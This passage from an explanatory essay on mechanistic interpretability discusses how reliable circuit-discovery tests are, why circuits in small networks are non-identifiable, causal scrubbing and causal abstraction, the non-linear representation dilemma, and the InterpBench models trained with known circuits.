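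With enough data, the independence test will reject a circuit because of a very weak trace of the behaviour elsewhere in the model. The equivalence test can be lenient because it counts wins and ignores their size, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in an average loss. Passing a test means only that the data revealed no fault, so a circuit passes more easily on a small dataset.

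Shi and colleagues also designed a less strict test of sufficiency, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than most random circuits. They concluded that the published circuits are far from random, although two of them could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

Later results suggest that beating random circuits is a weak test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and each outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. The random edges didn't have to form a path from input to output, so many of the sets probably couldn't have performed well. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to below half a percent in the others. These circuits are good by the usual standards, yet they often had less than half their edges in common.

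### Parts that recur and parts that belong to one task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured consistency and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

For each task, they ranked the model's nodes separately on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that are in the circuits of at least half the examples. They then measured how much of each example's circuit fell inside the task's circuit.

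To measure specificity, they zero-ablated a task's own circuit and compared the damage with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the *specificity gap* is 5 points. They ran everything with two ranking methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and RelP:

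| Nodes | Ranking method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable but barely specific to the task. With integrated gradients, ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as ablating the task's own. This seems to be because the circuits share most of their components, many of which are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

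For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each kind of component. This comparison alone is good evidence that the circuit is important, but it doesn't show that the circuit is important specifically for the task.

Shared components are weaker evidence that two tasks share an algorithm than earlier work assumed. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which found that GPT-2 medium reuses 78% of the heads from the Mary-and-John task in a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between addition and science questions, where a shared algorithm is much less plausible.

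There were exceptions. Ablating only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task did not change accuracy on that task, which makes sense if the model relies mostly on attention heads for it.

I am more cautious about the low recurrence of neurons across examples. A neuron that responds to the number 47 can matter for one sum and be irrelevant to the next, even if the model adds both pairs in the same way. The result shows that a fixed list of neurons describes the task badly, but not that the model has a new mechanism for each example.

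In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using latents didn't solve the problem. The overall pattern also held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation.

Changing the ranking method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap here is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, which means that two circuits of 100 nodes each would share about 37. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an overlap of 0.56, or about 72 shared nodes if each circuit had 100.

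These experiments ablated whole nodes. An MLP block could serve two tasks through different later heads, and path patching could cut one of those routes while leaving the other intact. Circuits of edges may therefore be more specific than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but these experiments did not test this.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

When two searches return different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms. Or many subsets of edges may work equally well, and small details of the data determine which one the search keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried to distinguish between these explanations.

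The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". The task is the same whether the tokens are common or rare, so the researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. They ran ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, pruning edges, on each band and on a mixed control set, using three fresh datasets for each.

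At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands (an overlap of 0.385 against 0.366 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model), and the difference was too consistent to be chance. The circuits for rare tokens were also larger in every model except the smallest.

To test what the extra edges did, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges, so edges that seemed specific to rare tokens helped nearly as much with common ones.

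Repeated searches on a single band showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. In models above 70 million parameters, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common edges lacked. When residual-stream activations were swapped between sentences from different bands, the output in those models followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time.

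A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too insensitive to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two cues, and the same circuit tests detected the difference.

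Differing circuits aren't good evidence of differing mechanisms until someone has run each circuit on the other's inputs. Even if each circuit also works on the other's inputs, the model could still treat rare tokens differently at particular token positions or through particular features inside a component, because these circuits consist of edges between whole heads and MLP blocks.

Many studies select edges but then test the circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of the nodes involved, including edges that the circuit supposedly excludes. For the edges common to all conditions, keeping these extra edges raised measured accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

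### Many explanations of one small network

In a very small network, we can list all the circuits that work. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

- $h_1$ is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- $h_2$ is 1 if both inputs are 1.
- $h_3$ is 1 if only the first input is 1.
- $h_4$ is 1 if only the second input is 1.

The network outputs 1 if $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It still gets all four possible inputs right if we zero $h_3$ and $h_4$, or if we zero $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead. Six of the 16 possible sets of neurons get every input right when we zero the other neurons.

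Preferring small circuits narrows the six down to two, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$. These describe different algorithms. The first is "at least one input, but not both", and the second is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both circuits have two neurons and a perfect faithfulness score, so neither criterion distinguishes them.

More tests help in this case. Removing either pair from the full network leaves the behaviour intact, so neither pair is necessary, and a completeness test would show that the network contains both. But the labels can also be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron outputs the number of inputs that are 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Either label may fit, depending on what the rest of the circuit can supply.

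Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) carried out this exercise on trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their values.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when their values were swapped between inputs. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. This is called *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence a method allows doesn't single out one explanation.

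The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

I think these counts overstate the number of interesting alternatives, because adding a harmless edge to a working circuit creates another working circuit, as in the four-neuron example. But some of the surviving explanations contradict each other, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

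Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or change the model's output may be satisfied with any circuit that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But a claim that the model uses one algorithm rather than another needs evidence that rules out the other.

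### Testing what a part represents

Path patching says where information flows. To test what the information *is*, the experimenter has to choose replacement values more carefully.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about how a model works by swapping values that should be interchangeable. The experimenter specifies which property of the input each part is supposed to represent. The procedure then works backwards from the output, replacing each part's value with its value on another input that has the same property. Parts that supposedly don't matter can take values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still show the behaviour after all these replacements.

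For example, suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry only the position of the repeated name. We can test this by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on a sentence that has unrelated names but the repeated name in the same place. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula $2.31p + 0.99t$ to their experiments. With the position right ($p = 1$) and the name unrelated ($t = 0$), it predicts a logit difference of 2.31 instead of 3.30, so the claim accounts for about 70% of the effect.

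*Causal abstraction* also uses swaps that should change the output, and checks whether the change matches an algorithm's prediction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm stores whether the left pair matches in one intermediate variable and whether the right pair matches in another, then compares the two.

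Suppose the left pair is two circles and the right pair is a star and a moon, so the answer is "no". If the algorithm's variable for the right pair is replaced with its value from another input, where the right pair is two moons, the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If a group of neurons represents that variable, copying those neurons' values from the second input should change the network's answer to "yes" too. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

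More formally, let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm, let $\tau$ translate the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ match each intervention $i$ on the network with one on the algorithm. The match is exact if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention considered. In other words, running the patched network and translating the result gives the same answer as running the patched algorithm.

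*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement of this kind doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is, so the experimenter must also assign separate parts of the network to separate variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one assignment can be valid.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

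Trained networks rarely represent one variable in one set of neurons. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers couldn't match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match it to the activations after rotating them. Experimenters therefore often learn a map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between inputs, undo the map and run the rest of the network. A rotation is a fairly restricted map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones.

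Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every possible output can be produced from some activation at each layer.
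- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

As a rough illustration, suppose a layer only gives each sentence its own serial number. You can't tell from the number 4,071 alone which name is repeated in that sentence, but a map with a large enough lookup table can supply the answer. After a swap, the same table can find an activation that makes the network output whatever the algorithm requires. The fit is perfect because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

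The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models against an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random, untrained weights. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. The fit of a linear map roughly followed the model's progress.

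This seems to me a strong objection to treating a high score as proof on its own. If an untrained network gets a perfect score on a test, passing that test can't distinguish networks that use the algorithm from those that don't.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the match is real but may not be a good explanation. An experimenter can use even a strange map to work out exactly how to control the network's output, and they are willing to call that an implementation of the algorithm. But people usually want an explanation to cover inputs they haven't tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A map fitted to particular inputs gives no reason to expect this. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions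 of a task.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. The score was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map. Fitting the map on some names and testing it on others is therefore a practical safeguard. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter, but they see no principled rule for how complex a map may be. They lean towards linear maps here but admit they can't formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

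The objection has less force against ordinary path patching, which uses a head's output as it stands, with no map to fit. SAE latents are an intermediate case. They depend on a learned encoder, but its training doesn't involve the algorithm under test, so it can't adjust the latents to fit that algorithm. The risk returns when a researcher looks through hundreds of latents and groups the ones that suit a favoured explanation.

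### Models with a known circuit

All these tests would be easier to judge if we already knew the model's circuit. One way to ensure that is to build the model with Tracr, the tool behind the compiled transformers mentioned earlier. Tracr turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so we know what every head and MLP block does.

The resulting models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features share directions. A search method could do well on them by relying on these properties and then fail on GPT-2 small.

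Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead *trained* transformers to follow known circuits. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The training rewards three things:

1. The model gives the right output.
2. If the trainer swaps the value of a circuit node between two inputs, the output changes as it would in the known algorithm.
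3. If the trainer swaps the value of a node *outside* the circuit, the output doesn't change.

The third condition is new, and the other two aren't enough without it. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$. One node, the official circuit, outputs $3x + 2$. Two others output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The answers are right and swapping the official node has the right effect, so the other two conditions hold. But if the input is 5 and we replace the output of the $x$ node with its output for an input of 1, the answer changes from 17 to 13. A search method that correctly included this node would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

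The trained models' weights resemble those of ordinary transformers much more closely than Tracr's do. Removing the parts that ACDC rejected also affected accuracy more as it does in ordinary models. On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep. Integrated gradients came close to ACDC, and plain attribution patching did badly.

That ranking doesn't always hold for larger natural models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, integrated gradients did far worse than ACDC at matched circuit sizes. The difference may be partly because the condition on outside nodes trains away backups and duplicate routes, leaving the known circuit as the only good answer. An experimenter can't assume that GPT-2 small has only one good answer.

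Size is less of an obstacle for the Shakespeare model. InterpBench's Mary-and-John model has six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, the same width as the model that Lai and colleagues studied. An experimenter could first try the whole procedure, including SAEs, on the InterpBench model and check whether the latents recover the known variables. But that model performs only one task, so it has far fewer features to pack into its 64 dimensions than a model that has learned to spell, punctuate and lay out a play.
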